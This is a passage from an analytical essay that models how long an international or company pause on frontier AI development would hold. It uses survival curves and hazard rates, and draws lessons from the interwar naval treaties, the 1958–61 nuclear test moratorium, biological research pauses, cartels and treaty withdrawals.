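The later rows extrapolate a long way, since five years of doubling every six months would multiply compute about a thousandfold. But they show that effective delay levels off later than holding time. Lengthening the nominal pause from 12 months to 24 raises the expected holding time by 55% and the expected effective delay by 77%. Holding time reaches 90% of its ceiling at a nominal length of 46 months, and effective delay reaches 90% of its own at about 56 months.

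The later months of a pause add more delay than the early ones. The first month delays the last milestone by 0.36 months, and the twelfth delays it by another 0.52. In a very long pause, each further month adds almost a full month of delay, because faster research can never make up more than the 18 months that takeoff would have taken.

Each month added to a pause adds no more expected holding time than the month before, whatever the survival curve, but it can add more effective delay. Extending a pause slightly beyond length L adds g′(L) × S(L) of effective delay per unit of added length, and g′ rises while S falls. In Gan's scenario, the product rises at first if the hazard is constant and below about 0.037 a month, or 0.45 a year. At the previous section's illustrative hazard of 0.2 a year, an added month adds 0.35 months of delay at the start and 0.46 at a length of about 26 months, after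 which the gain falls, so a negotiator who looked only at holding time would stop asking for a longer pause too soon.

### Terms for the restart

These figures are for companies that return to full-speed research as soon as the pause ends, but companies could restart more slowly. After a year's pause, a company in Gan's scenario has four times as much compute as before. If it puts an eighth of that into capability research instead of the usual half, it follows its original schedule exactly twelve months late, and the rest of its compute can go to safety research or to customers.

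If the parties to the twelve-month pause agree to restart in this way after it runs its full term, the expected effective delay rises from 3.9 months to 7.6, with the same pause length and hazard. This assumes a hazard of 0.05 a month, which gives the pause a 55% chance of running its full term, and a return to full speed if it collapses early. The 7.6 months is an upper limit, because the restart terms would have to hold for another 18 months and could also collapse.

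How much the lost delay matters depends on what the pause is for. Gan's scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is another AI Futures Project judgement. A year's pause at the start of takeoff cuts that chance to 15% if the idle research compute is moved to safety work and the restart is slow. A year's pause that begins six weeks into takeoff and ends with a return to full-speed research cuts it to 20%, although by the formula above it delays the last milestone by less than six months. Most of the benefit comes from safety research done during the pause, and expected holding time is a better measure of that than delay. That conclusion depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

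## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 and a risk that rises

The company pauses of 2026 were too short to show whether the risk of collapse changes as a pause goes on. Between the world wars, the five strongest naval powers agreed not to start building new battleships, which most admirals regarded as the core of a fleet, and that halt held for fifteen years. It lasted through its first decade, and the powers extended it. When it came up for extension again, Japan wanted to leave, and the American and British governments no longer thought the treaties essential to their security.

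### A ten-year halt that lasted fifteen

On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing to stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap many existing ones and hold the fleets to fixed ratios. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty along these lines in February 1922. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the Americans and the British 525,000 tons of capital ships each and the Japanese 315,000, or 60% as much. It banned laying down new capital ships until 12 November 1931, with a few exceptions, such as letting Britain build two and letting France and Italy start replacing old ships in 1927.

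A 2010 history published by the U.S. Naval Institute describes the next five years as a success. The powers scrapped ships as promised, and finance ministers cut naval budgets. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to extend the limits to smaller warships, but the battleship halt stayed in force. After the stock market crash of 1929, naval limits looked like an easy way to save money, and the powers met again in London. The treaty they signed in April 1930 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) extended the halt to the end of 1936, though it let France and Italy build the ships they could have started in 1927 and 1929. It also limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the three largest navies, and committed the powers to another conference in 1935.

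On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Its delegates walked out of the next London conference on 15 January 1936, and both treaties' limits on fleet size lapsed at the end of that year. The halt therefore lasted until its extended end date, but the Washington treaty would have stayed in force and kept limiting fleet size if Japan had not given notice.

### What weakened the treaties

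Some of the pressure came from the halt itself. The Washington treaty let a navy replace a capital ship twenty years after its completion. By 1935 the existing fleets were close to that age, according to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019). With every year that passed without new battleships, the old ones became less useful and admirals wanted to replace more of them.

Rivalry also moved to ships that the first treaty hardly limited. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, describes how Japan built fast, heavily gunned cruisers as substitutes for battleships. At Geneva, the British wanted 70 cruisers to protect their trade routes, which would have required at least twice the tonnage the Americans proposed. The Japanese wanted 70% of American strength instead of 60%, because their planners thought they needed that much to win in home waters.

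The 60% ratio did the most damage inside Japan. Admiral Kanji Katō had opposed it from the start and built a faction against the treaties. The 1930 compromise gave Japan nearly 70% in smaller warships overall but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers, and Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get it approved. Six weeks later an attacker shot Hamaguchi, who died after months of illness. Katō's allies gradually drove the treaties' supporters out of influential navy posts. By the mid-1930s, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), the Japanese public saw the ratio as a claim to national and racial superiority.

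Events outside the treaties added to the strain. Japan invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations. Italy started two battleships in 1934 and France answered with one in 1935, while Germany, which had signed neither treaty, began to rebuild its fleet. Governments also changed their minds about the economics. In the 1920s they had believed that cutting naval budgets would help their economies, but by the mid-1930s they had found that spending on warships could revive growth.

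Historians disagree about how much the powers cheated. Naval Gazing refers to extensive cheating by Japan, Italy and Germany, such as building a nominally 10,000-ton ship at about 12,000 tons. The American agency's study concluded that the signatories appear to have honoured the naval treaties, even though there was no inspection body and navies relied on their attachés for information. It also found no support in Japanese records for the rumour that Japan was secretly fortifying its Pacific islands. But American officials believed the rumour and came to doubt that Japan would keep any promise. Distrust can therefore grow during an agreement even if the suspected violation never happened.

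### What two years' notice bought

The Washington treaty bound its five members until at least the end of 1936. Any one of them could end it for all five, then or later, by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the end of 1936. If it had missed that deadline, it would not have had to wait much longer, since notice in June 1935 would have ended the treaty in June 1937.

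*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* explained that Japan's government considered the ratio system unacceptable. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly and acted alone when they refused. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, Hull (1934) replied for the United States that the limits remained in force and that governments had two years to negotiate. The treaty also required them to meet within a year of the notice, and they did.

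The talks failed, but the notice rule still separated the decision to leave from the end of the limits by two years. The value of such a gap is easy to calculate. Take the ten-year pause with an illustrative constant hazard of 0.2 a year, and let the hazard now describe the decision to leave. With two years' notice, the first two years are safe, and only a decision in the first eight years can shorten the pause. The expected holding time is

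2 + H(8) = 2 + (1 − e^(−1.6))/0.2 = 5.99 years,

compared with 4.32 years without notice. The rule adds 20 months, while doubling the nominal length to twenty years would add only seven.

This assumes that a party leaving the agreement keeps to the limits until its notice runs out, and that its rivals do too. Battleships took years to build in plain view, so navies had less to fear from a rival that started early. In an AI pause, a country could use the notice period to buy chips and prepare its research, and might secretly resume training before the period ended. The rule might also make parties more willing to give notice, because leaving would no longer cause an immediate crisis.

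### Why one case cannot fit a curve

The naval treaties illustrate how risk can grow during a long halt, but one case cannot establish how quickly it grew, or even that it grew at all. Japan gave notice nearly 13 years after the signing in Washington. A constant hazard of 0.077 a year, which gives an average life of 13 years, fits that observation, but so do many rising hazards. Anyone looking back from a collapse would probably find causes that had been building up, even if the collapse had been bad luck.

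The risk did not climb steadily either. The Depression made an agreement easier in 1930 but later gave governments a reason to build warships. The quarrel at Geneva may have improved the London conference's chances, because the leaders who attended were determined not to repeat it.

The two models below therefore use only illustrative parameter values, not estimates from naval history, to show how a rising risk would affect the length of a pause.

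### A risk that rises in a straight line

Engineers often describe parts that wear out with a Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/a)^k).

The scale a is in years, and k determines how the hazard changes over time. At k = 1 the hazard is constant. Above 1 it rises, and at k = 2 it rises linearly from zero, with h(t) = 2t/a². At very large k almost every collapse happens close to year a, as if the pause had a fixed collapse date.

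Comparing two pauses that would each last five years on average without an end date isolates the effect of the rising hazard. One has a constant hazard of 0.2 a year. The other has k = 2, which makes its average a√π/2, so a is 5.64 years. Its hazard starts at zero, passes 0.2 after about 3.2 years and reaches 0.63 at year ten. If it is planned to last L years, its expected holding time is 5 × erf(L/a) years, where erf is the error function, available in most spreadsheets.

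| Nominal length (years) | Chance of running full term, constant risk | Chance of running full term, rising risk | Expected holding time, constant risk | Expected holding time, rising risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 97% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 55% | 75% | 2.26 | 2.74 |
| 5 | 37% | 46% | 3.16 | 3.95 |
| 10 | 14% | 4% | 4.32 | 4.94 |
| 15 | 5% | 0.1% | 4.75 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 2% | Almost 0 | 4.91 | 5.00 |

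The pause with the rising risk holds for longer on average at every nominal length in the table. This is because both pauses have the same average life of five years, which is the total area under each survival curve. The curve with the rising risk is higher for the first 6.4 years and lower afterwards, so more of its area comes early, where it counts towards the average even for a short pause.

A rising risk also makes the expected delay level off sooner. Extending the pause from ten years to twenty adds 0.59 years (seven months) under the constant risk, but only 0.06 years (about three weeks) under the rising one. The expected delay reaches 90% of its ceiling at a nominal length of 6.6 years under the rising risk, compared with 11.5 years under the constant one. But going from three years to five adds 1.21 years under the rising risk and only 0.90 under the constant one. With the average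 life held fixed, a negotiator who expects the risk to rise therefore has more reason to insist on five years instead of three, and less reason to insist on twenty instead of ten, than one who expects it to stay constant.

If a pause's term is long enough for the expected delay to reach 90% of its ceiling, the pause has a 26% chance of running its full term under the rising risk, compared with 10% under the constant risk. When the risk rises, a pause can have a fair chance of reaching its end date and yet gain little from a later one, because the added years would be riskier than any before them.

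This gives a simple limit on what extra length can add. Suppose that the hazard never falls below its level at the scheduled end, h(L). A pause that got that far would then last at most another 1/h(L) years on average, however late its new end date. Seen from the first day, any extension therefore adds at most

S(L)/h(L).

For the pause with k = 2, the limit at ten years is 0.043/0.63, or about 0.07 years, and removing the end date would add 0.06 years. A negotiator can use this limit without choosing a curve. If a proposal has a 40% chance of running its full term, and the hazard by then is 0.5 a year and not expected to fall, no extension can add more than 0.8 years. The limit does not hold if the risk later falls, for instance because it peaked at a renewal date.

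### A risk that doubles every few years

Some risks grow in proportion to their size. Actuaries have long used the Gompertz model for human death rates, which double at regular intervals through most of adult life. If the hazard starts at h₀ and doubles every d years, the survival curve is

S(t) = exp(−(h₀d/ln 2)(2^(t/d) − 1)).

If the hazard starts at 0.05 a year and doubles every three years, it reaches 0.2 after six years, 0.5 after ten and 1.6 after fifteen. The pause would then have an 81% chance of lasting three years, a 62% chance of lasting five, a 14% chance of lasting ten and about a one in 800 chance of lasting fifteen.

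The constant hazard of 0.2 also gives a 14% chance of lasting ten years. Yet a ten-year pause holds for 6.02 years on average under the doubling risk and 4.32 under the constant one, because failures come later under the doubling risk. A second decade adds more under the constant risk, seven months compared with two and a half. So estimating how long a pause will hold on average, or how much a longer term would add, requires some idea of when failures would come as well as the chance that the pause will run its full term.

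If the risk of collapse keeps doubling, the early years of a pause are a poor guide to the later ones. A pause with no end date would last twenty years on average if the hazard stayed at its initial 0.05, but only 6.2 years if it doubled as assumed here. The naval halt also looked secure for its first five years. Early compliance with an AI pause would be just as consistent with a rising risk as with a low and stable one.

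The drafters of this pause would gain far more from lowering the risk than from a longer term:

| Change to the ten-year pause | Expected holding time (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.02 |
| Nominal length doubled to 20 years | 6.23 |
| Hazard doubles every six years instead of three | 7.07 |
| Starting hazard halved to 0.025 | 7.54 |

Halving the starting hazard only delays the rise in risk, because the hazard reaches its original starting level after three years. It is still the best of these changes for a ten-year pause. For a pause with no end date, slowing the hazard's growth does slightly better, giving an average life of 8.7 years compared with 8.4 for halving the starting hazard.

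### Whether an AI pause would follow this pattern

The risk would probably rise for several reasons. Cheaper computing and better algorithms would make a secret breakout easier every year. The reward for leaving would also grow if companies kept adding chips, much as it did for the navies, which had more old battleships to replace each year. Alarm may fade too. OpenAI's pauses followed recent incidents, but a government in the eighth year of a pause might be led by people who remember the danger only vaguely and see the cost in every budget. Countries outside the agreement could add to the pressure, as Germany did in the 1930s.

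The risk could also stay level or fall. Verification technology could improve faster than methods of hiding chips. Inspectors and officials would gain experience, although in Japan the officials who supported the treaties lost their positions. A long pause might also shrink the frontier AI industry. If investors moved their money elsewhere and researchers changed fields, fewer people would lobby for a restart, and recruiting for a secret project would be harder.

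The naval record suggests that a smaller AI industry would not always make an agreement safer. Costlow cites the historian John Maurer's argument that Britain and the United States were so slow to rebuild their navies that Japanese leaders saw a chance to match them. A country that let its AI industry shrink during a pause might likewise tempt a rival to leave the agreement, since the rival could expect a long lead. The temptation would be weaker if both countries' industries shrank together and each country could see that the other's had shrunk.

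The terms of a pause can affect which pattern it follows. A limit on chip production would slow the growth in the reward for leaving, but the parties would also have to agree on the limit and inspect for compliance.

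## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 and pauses that must be renewed

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 without a treaty or inspectors. The Western offer ran for one year, whereas the naval powers had committed themselves for ten years before anyone had to decide whether to continue. A pause that must be renewed can break down in the middle of a term, like any other, but it can also end because a government chooses not to extend it.

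### A halt without a treaty

Open-air nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout around the world, and by 1958 public alarm about it had become politically important. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history based on declassified documents, describes how the Soviet Union put pressure on Washington by stopping its own tests at the end of March. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions of one kiloton or more, and 90% of underground explosions of five kilotons or more.

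In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, issued the day after the experts finished their report, President Eisenhower (1958) offered to stop testing for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Under a treaty, he would extend the halt one year at a time, provided that inspections were working and talks on wider arms control were making progress.

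*Letter Dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (Arkadev, 1958) gave the United Nations the Soviet reply. In it, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, accepted talks from 31 October but called a one-year halt to testing meaningless, because a country needs a year to prepare its next series of tests anyway. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), a history by a scientist who helped run the American tests, supports his objection. It describes laboratories that spent early 1959 planning for new tests in November, when the year would be up.

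All three countries rushed through final tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union kept testing until 3 November, after the talks had opened. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) declared that the Soviet tests released the United States from its offer, but he continued the suspension "for the time being", so the moratorium survived a breach in its first week.

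### The moratorium expires and holds

In August 1959 Eisenhower extended the halt by two months, to the end of the year. According to Time, he overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme. The Geneva talks had just recessed to await his meeting with Khrushchev, and resuming tests before the two men had spoken made little sense. On 28 August the Soviet government announced that it would not test again unless the Western powers did. Peking Review's *A Test of Good Faith* (1959) called this pledge a test of Western sincerity.

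As the new deadline approached, the commission's chairman, John McCone, said he would accept an extension only on a "week-to-week" basis, according to *U.S. A-Test Ban*, a newspaper report from that November (Papers Past). Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, wanted testing to resume. Eisenhower let the halt expire on 31 December and considered the United States free to resume testing, but promised to announce any resumption in advance (Eisenhower, 1959, *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). Khrushchev repeated the next day that the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did.

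The moratorium formally expired at the end of 1959, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain went another twenty months without a test, longer than they had gone before it expired. Until then, the halt had needed an American president's decision to keep it going. Now it would continue on the American side unless he decided to end it and announced that to the world. That change probably helped the halt last, although the negotiations and the fear of international criticism would have discouraged testing anyway.

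The negotiations stalled over inspections. American data from the last tests of 1958 suggested that the Geneva system could reliably detect underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, also calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would produce only about 1/300 of the expected seismic signal. Washington therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but Moscow regarded such visits as spying. Burr and Montford note that the American data turned out to have made detection look harder than it was.

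By the spring of 1960 the two sides had nearly agreed on a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests, and on a further moratorium covering the small ones. They still had to settle how many inspections to allow and how long the new moratorium would last. Eisenhower warned that the moratorium would be a personal commitment and could not bind his successor. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement at that month's summit disappeared.

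France, which had joined neither the moratorium nor the talks, exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. The following year a Soviet negotiator accused the Americans and British of dragging out the talks so that France, their ally, could keep testing. After the fourth French test, in April 1961, he warned that further French tests might compel the Soviet Union to resume its own.

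The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. It cited the French tests and the Western military build-up during that summer's crisis over Berlin. These may have been pretexts. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev had told an American envoy in July that his scientists were pressing him to test, and a Soviet negotiator later said the Soviet Union had resumed because the United States was ahead in weapons development. The 45 Soviet tests that followed in 65 days must have taken months to prepare.

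The United States might soon have ended the moratorium itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had urged President John F. Kennedy to resume testing, and Americans polled in July favoured this by more than two to one, even if the Soviet Union did not resume. A panel of scientists told Kennedy in August that it had found no evidence of secret Soviet tests and saw no urgent technical need for American ones. He decided to prepare for underground tests but not to carry them out yet.

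The halt had weakened American readiness to test more than Soviet readiness. The United States fired an underground shot in Nevada on 15 September, as the Nevada National Security Site records, but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962. Less than a year into the moratorium, it had disbanded the scientific group that ran its Pacific tests in order to save money. Ogle thought this was possibly the most serious single step in the loss of American readiness. Even a pause agreed for short terms can leave one side less ready to restart than the other.

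### A survival curve with steps

The moratorium suggests a model with two kinds of risk. Suppose that a pause consists of up to ten one-year terms. During each term it faces a constant hazard of h = 0.1 a year, and at the end of each of the first nine the parties fail to renew it with probability p = 0.2. Both numbers are illustrative. If m is the number of renewal dates that have passed by time t, the survival curve is

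S(t) = (1 − p)^m × e^(−ht).

The first factor multiplies the curve by 0.8 at each renewal date, and the second is a smooth decline. On a graph, the curve slopes gently for a year, drops at the renewal date, and then repeats the pattern. The table shows what happens to 1,000 such pauses.

| Year | Holding at start | Collapse during the year | Holding at year's end | Not renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
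| 1 | 1,000 | 95 | 905 | 181 |
| 2 | 724 | 69 | 655 | 131 |
| 3 | 524 | 50 | 474 | 95 |
| 4 | 379 | 36 | 343 | 69 |
| 10 | 55 | 5 | 49 | – |

A term that begins lasts 0.952 years on average, because of the chance of collapse along the way. The chance that one term leads to another is 0.8 × 0.905, or 0.724. The expected holding time is therefore

0.952 × (1 + 0.724 + 0.724² + … + 0.724⁹) = 3.31 years.

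Unlimited renewals would raise this only to 3.45 years, and allowing just an eleventh term would add two weeks.

Because of the steps, the chance that the pause will hold for another year also depends on the date. It is 90% the day after a renewal and 72% the day before one. A laboratory planning a year of safety research that depends on the pause would do well to start just after a renewal.

A single ten-year term with the same hazard of 0.1 would hold for 6.32 years on average, nearly twice as long. But governments may find a ten-year commitment harder to tolerate, so its hazard could be higher. The last column below gives the hazard at which a single term loses its advantage.

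| Total length (years) | Expected holding time, one-year terms | Expected holding time, single term at h = 0.1 | Break-even hazard for the single term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.81 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 2.59 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 2.76 | 3.93 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 3.31 | 6.32 | 0.28 |

For the ten-year pause, annual renewal does better only if the longer commitment raises the hazard from 0.1 to more than about 0.28. The yearly risk of collapse would then rise from under 10% to at least about 25%.

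A government that wants to leave and has no renewal date to wait for may leave mid-term. If the whole 20% yearly risk of non-renewal, a hazard of 0.223, carried over into a single ten-year term, the total hazard would be 0.323, and the commitment would be expected to hold for only 2.97 years. To be expected to hold longer than a pause renewed annually, the ten-year commitment has to prevent at least about 17% of the departures that annual renewal would have allowed. A treaty with serious consequences for leaving could probably do that, but a promise that a leader can withdraw with an announcement might not.

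Negotiators who cannot get a single long term have other ways to lengthen the pause.

| Change to the ten one-year terms | Expected holding time (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.31 |
| Hazard during terms halved to 0.05 | 3.82 |
| Chance of non-renewal halved to 10% | 4.47 |
| Five two-year terms instead | 4.62 |
| Two five-year terms instead | 5.84 |

The last two rows assume that the chance of non-renewal stays at 20% on each date, however long the next term. It might rise, since a government willing to grant one more year could refuse to grant five. Halving the chance of non-renewal may be the easier change, because the drafters could let the pause continue unless a party objects. The text of the Washington naval treaty provided for this after 1936, and the test moratorium in effect worked the same way after it formally expired.

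Short terms can still be useful, because a government may be unable to offer longer ones. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission disliked even a one-year halt, and Eisenhower might not have been able to offer a ten-year one. If the alternative to annual renewal is no pause at all, 3.3 years is a good result.

### Pauses that end in rules

Some pauses end because their purpose has been met. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. They also called for an international meeting, which was held in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the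 risk, and the US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines the next year.

The American government's pause on gain-of-function research followed a similar course. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious in mammals. It planned to keep the pause until it had a policy for deciding which experiments to fund. The pause ended in December 2017, after 38 months, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such proposals.

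Both biological pauses had a planned replacement that the people in charge could put in place. Biologists wanted to get back to work and largely trusted one another to follow shared rules, while the American government controlled its own grants and needed no rival's consent. The test moratorium was also supposed to lead to a treaty with inspections, but that required Washington and Moscow to settle the question that divided them. OpenAI's pauses of 2026 resemble the biological ones because the company restarted work as new controls came in.

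The policy that replaces a pause can be weaker than the pause. The 2017 procedure covered only research that the health department was considering funding, so it did not apply to similar work that others paid for.

### Why not every ending is a failure

Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. A pause can end in several ways, and whichever comes first rules out the rest, just as a patient who dies of a heart attack cannot later die of cancer. To handle this, they calculate a separate hazard for each kind of ending, dividing the number of endings of that kind by the total time that all the pauses spent in force. In *Cabinet survival and competing risks*, Diermeier and Stevenson took this approach to governments, separating those that ended in an early election from those replaced by a new cabinet without one.

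The renewable pauses above show how large the error can be. Of the 1,000, about 331 collapse during a term, 620 end at a renewal date and 49 run the full ten years. Together they spend 3,310 years in force. Counting only collapses gives a hazard of 0.1 a year, the value used in the model. Counting every early ending gives 0.29, nearly three times as much. Whether the 620 belong in the count depends on why the parties did not renew. Some may have given up, while others may have had rules ready.

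The three historical pauses give a similar ratio. The test moratorium lasted 34 months, the recombinant-DNA pause seven and the gain-of-function pause 38, or 6.6 years in all. The hazard is 0.46 a year counting all three endings, but 0.15 counting only the one that was a collapse. Three hand-picked cases are far too few to estimate the risk for an AI pause, and even in large collections of agreements, collapses would have to be separated from other endings.

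Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a pause with no end date has a hazard of collapse of 0.1 a year and a hazard of replacement by rules of 0.2. Within five years, it has a 26% chance of collapsing and a 52% chance of being replaced by rules, for a 78% chance of ending. An analyst who mistakenly counts every ending as a failure would report the chance of collapse as 78%, three times the true figure.

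The expected holding time is 3.3 years under either description, because it measures only the time until the pause ends, however it ends. Two pauses with the same expected holding time can still differ in effective delay, because everyone may return to full speed after a collapse, while rules can keep slowing development after the pause is over.

Separating the risks assumes that the hazard of collapse would stay the same if nobody were writing rules, and it probably would not. A hazard of 0.1 a year gives a 39% chance of collapse within five years only on that assumption. The biologists of 1974 were willing to wait partly because they expected a meeting within months. If the meeting had kept slipping, some laboratories would presumably have gone back to work. The good record of pauses that ended in rules is therefore weak evidence of how an open-ended ban would fare.

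The moratorium can be classed as a pause that collapsed or as one that rules eventually replaced, depending on when someone judges it. For anyone counting on an unbroken halt, it collapsed on 1 September 1961. A historian might instead say that rules replaced it, because the talks it had made room for led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three nuclear powers signed in August 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it let underground testing continue. It also came almost two years after the moratorium collapsed, and the United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

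## Records of cartels and treaties, and a risk nobody knows

The three historical pauses gave a hazard of 0.46 a year when every ending counted, and 0.15 when only the collapse of the test moratorium did. Larger collections of agreements don't narrow that range. Researchers have measured how long cartels, ceasefires and treaties last, or how often members leave them. Like a pause, these agreements bind parties who might gain by leaving, but the measured rates differ by a factor of nearly fifty, and none comes from a halt among AI developers. A negotiator therefore can't be sure which hazard to use, and that uncertainty changes how much a longer pause is worth.

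### How long cartels last

A cartel is an agreement among competing companies to keep prices high, usually by limiting sales or dividing up customers. No court will enforce it, so it lasts only while its members choose to honor it. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 and a range from about one year to 29. *Evaluating Leniency* (Zhou) notes that several other recent studies found similar averages.

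The cartels operated for a combined 654 years and had 81 endings, which gives a hazard of 0.124 a year. That figure depends heavily on which endings count, because the authorities broke up most of the cartels, while governments that had agreed to an AI pause would be trying to preserve it.

| Endings counted | Number | Hazard a year | Average life at that hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81 | 0.124 | 8 years |
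| All except those the authorities forced | 32 | 0.049 | 20 years |
| Only cheating or competition from outsiders | 13 | 0.020 | 50 years |

The 32 include 17 cartels that ended when a member confessed in exchange for amnesty. Levenstein and Suslow class these with the cartels that fell apart by themselves, because a company confesses when leaving is more profitable than staying. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, for example, told the authorities about one cartel that no longer had much effect on prices, but not about another that was still working well. A member that confesses resembles a government that withdraws from a pause, so 0.049 is probably the most useful of the three figures.

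The risk also seems to have changed as the cartels aged. About 30% lasted less than five years and 23% lasted more than ten, which implies an average hazard of about 0.07 per year in the first five years and 0.22 in the next five. Cartels that got past ten years lasted roughly another eight on average, which implies a hazard of about 0.13.

The early rise in the hazard may not be real, because a cartel that fails within months rarely attracts investigators. Levenstein and Suslow warn that their average duration may therefore be too long. If another 90 or so cartels failed within five years without anyone noticing, the true hazard was level for the first decade.

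### Agreements that outlast the data

Some agreements are still in force when a study ends, so researchers know only that they lasted beyond the last date observed. Statisticians call such records censored. Anthropic's pretraining delay was a censored record in early December 2026 because it had begun but not ended.

An earlier study by Suslow, which Levenstein and Suslow summarise, shows how much censoring can matter. It covered 71 cartel episodes between 1920 and 1939. The 28 that ended before the Second World War lasted 3.7 years on average. The war cut off the other 43, and the average for all 71 was 8.3 years.

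A researcher who looked only at the 28 completed cartels would calculate a hazard of 1/3.7, or 0.27 a year. That leaves out the most durable cartels, which are the ones most likely to have been running when the war came. Treating all 71 durations as complete lives gives 0.12, which is still too high, because it counts 43 interruptions as failures. If the hazard is constant, the correct estimate divides the endings that researchers observed by all the time that the cartels spent in force, including the censored ones:

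28/(71 × 8.3) = 28/589 ≈ 0.048 a year.

At that hazard, a cartel would last 21 years on average, more than five times as long as the completed cartels lasted. The hazard is also very close to the 0.049 for modern cartels that the authorities did not break up.

An economist studying why cartels fall apart can reasonably treat a war as an interruption, but a war between the parties is one way an AI pause could collapse. Counting the 43 as endings brings the hazard back to 0.12, so this choice changes the estimate by a factor of two and a half.

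Censoring also complicates the record of treaties. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) found that 14% of the multilateral treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949 had lost at least one member, compared with a smaller share of recent ones. He suggests that treaties may have a "shelf life". That may be right, but older treaties have also had more years in which a member could leave, so a constant annual risk of exit would produce the same broad pattern.

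### Treaties that states rarely leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004. Of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 had lost a member. Even among the 265 treaties of 1945–49, only 14% had lost a member over some 57 years, which implies a hazard of first withdrawal of 0.0026 a year. An AI pause with that hazard would last nearly 400 years on average.

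Nobody should plan on that, because many treaties require little of their members, and some only record what governments were already doing. Helfer also stresses that withdrawal is different from breach. His count would leave out a state that violates a treaty for years without formally leaving it. It would also leave out the end of the nuclear test moratorium, because there was no treaty to leave.

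Some of the withdrawals Helfer counted were harmless. Governments clear out obsolete treaties, and joining a revised labour convention can automatically end membership of the old one. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counted only cases in which one state left while the others remained bound. He found 572 between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications. That is about 0.8 exits per hundred, compared with 4.8 in Helfer's data. The difference in definitions probably explains part of the gap.

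The more serious problem is selection. Governments mostly sign agreements they expect to be able to keep, and proposals that nobody would sign leave no record of how long they would have lasted. For instance, the British and Americans never agreed on cruisers at Geneva in 1927, so a treaty that might have been short-lived is missing from the data. A strict AI pause might have more in common with the failed proposals than with the average treaty. If campaigners persuaded reluctant governments to sign one, its hazard could well be higher than that of agreements governments wanted from the start.

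The terms that persuade states to sign an agreement can also make it fragile. Helfer argues that an easy exit encourages more states to join and to promise more, but gives each of them less reason to rely on the others. Negotiators of arms control treaties often try to balance these effects by allowing a state to withdraw only when extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, though the state itself decides whether that has happened.

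Schmidt also notes that one exit from a treaty makes others more likely, and only 222 of his 572 exits were the first from their treaty. A treaty with a hundred members can survive several exits, but a pause among the few countries able to build frontier AI would probably end with the first.

Leaving a treaty seems to do a country modest diplomatic harm. Schmidt compared how often states ratified agreements with a withdrawing country before and after it left. In the seven years after a withdrawal, ratifications by the treaty's other members fell by 7.9% relative to those by countries outside it. The effect was larger for prominent withdrawals, and leaving a security or economic treaty also hurt cooperation on other subjects. Even so, a government that expected a decisive lead in AI would probably accept the harm.

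### Terms that go with a longer life

These studies also estimate which features of an agreement are associated with a lower hazard. Levenstein and Suslow used a proportional hazards model, which assumes that each feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor whatever the cartel's age. A hazard ratio of 0.5 means that a cartel with the feature has half the risk of ending that an otherwise similar cartel has. The ratios below are for cartels that ended without the authorities forcing them to.

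| Feature of the cartel | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Agreed scheme for compensating members | 0.14 |
| Active help from a trade association | 0.22 |
| A member unable to cover its interest payments | 3.4 |
| Retaliation against suspected cheats | 4.1 |

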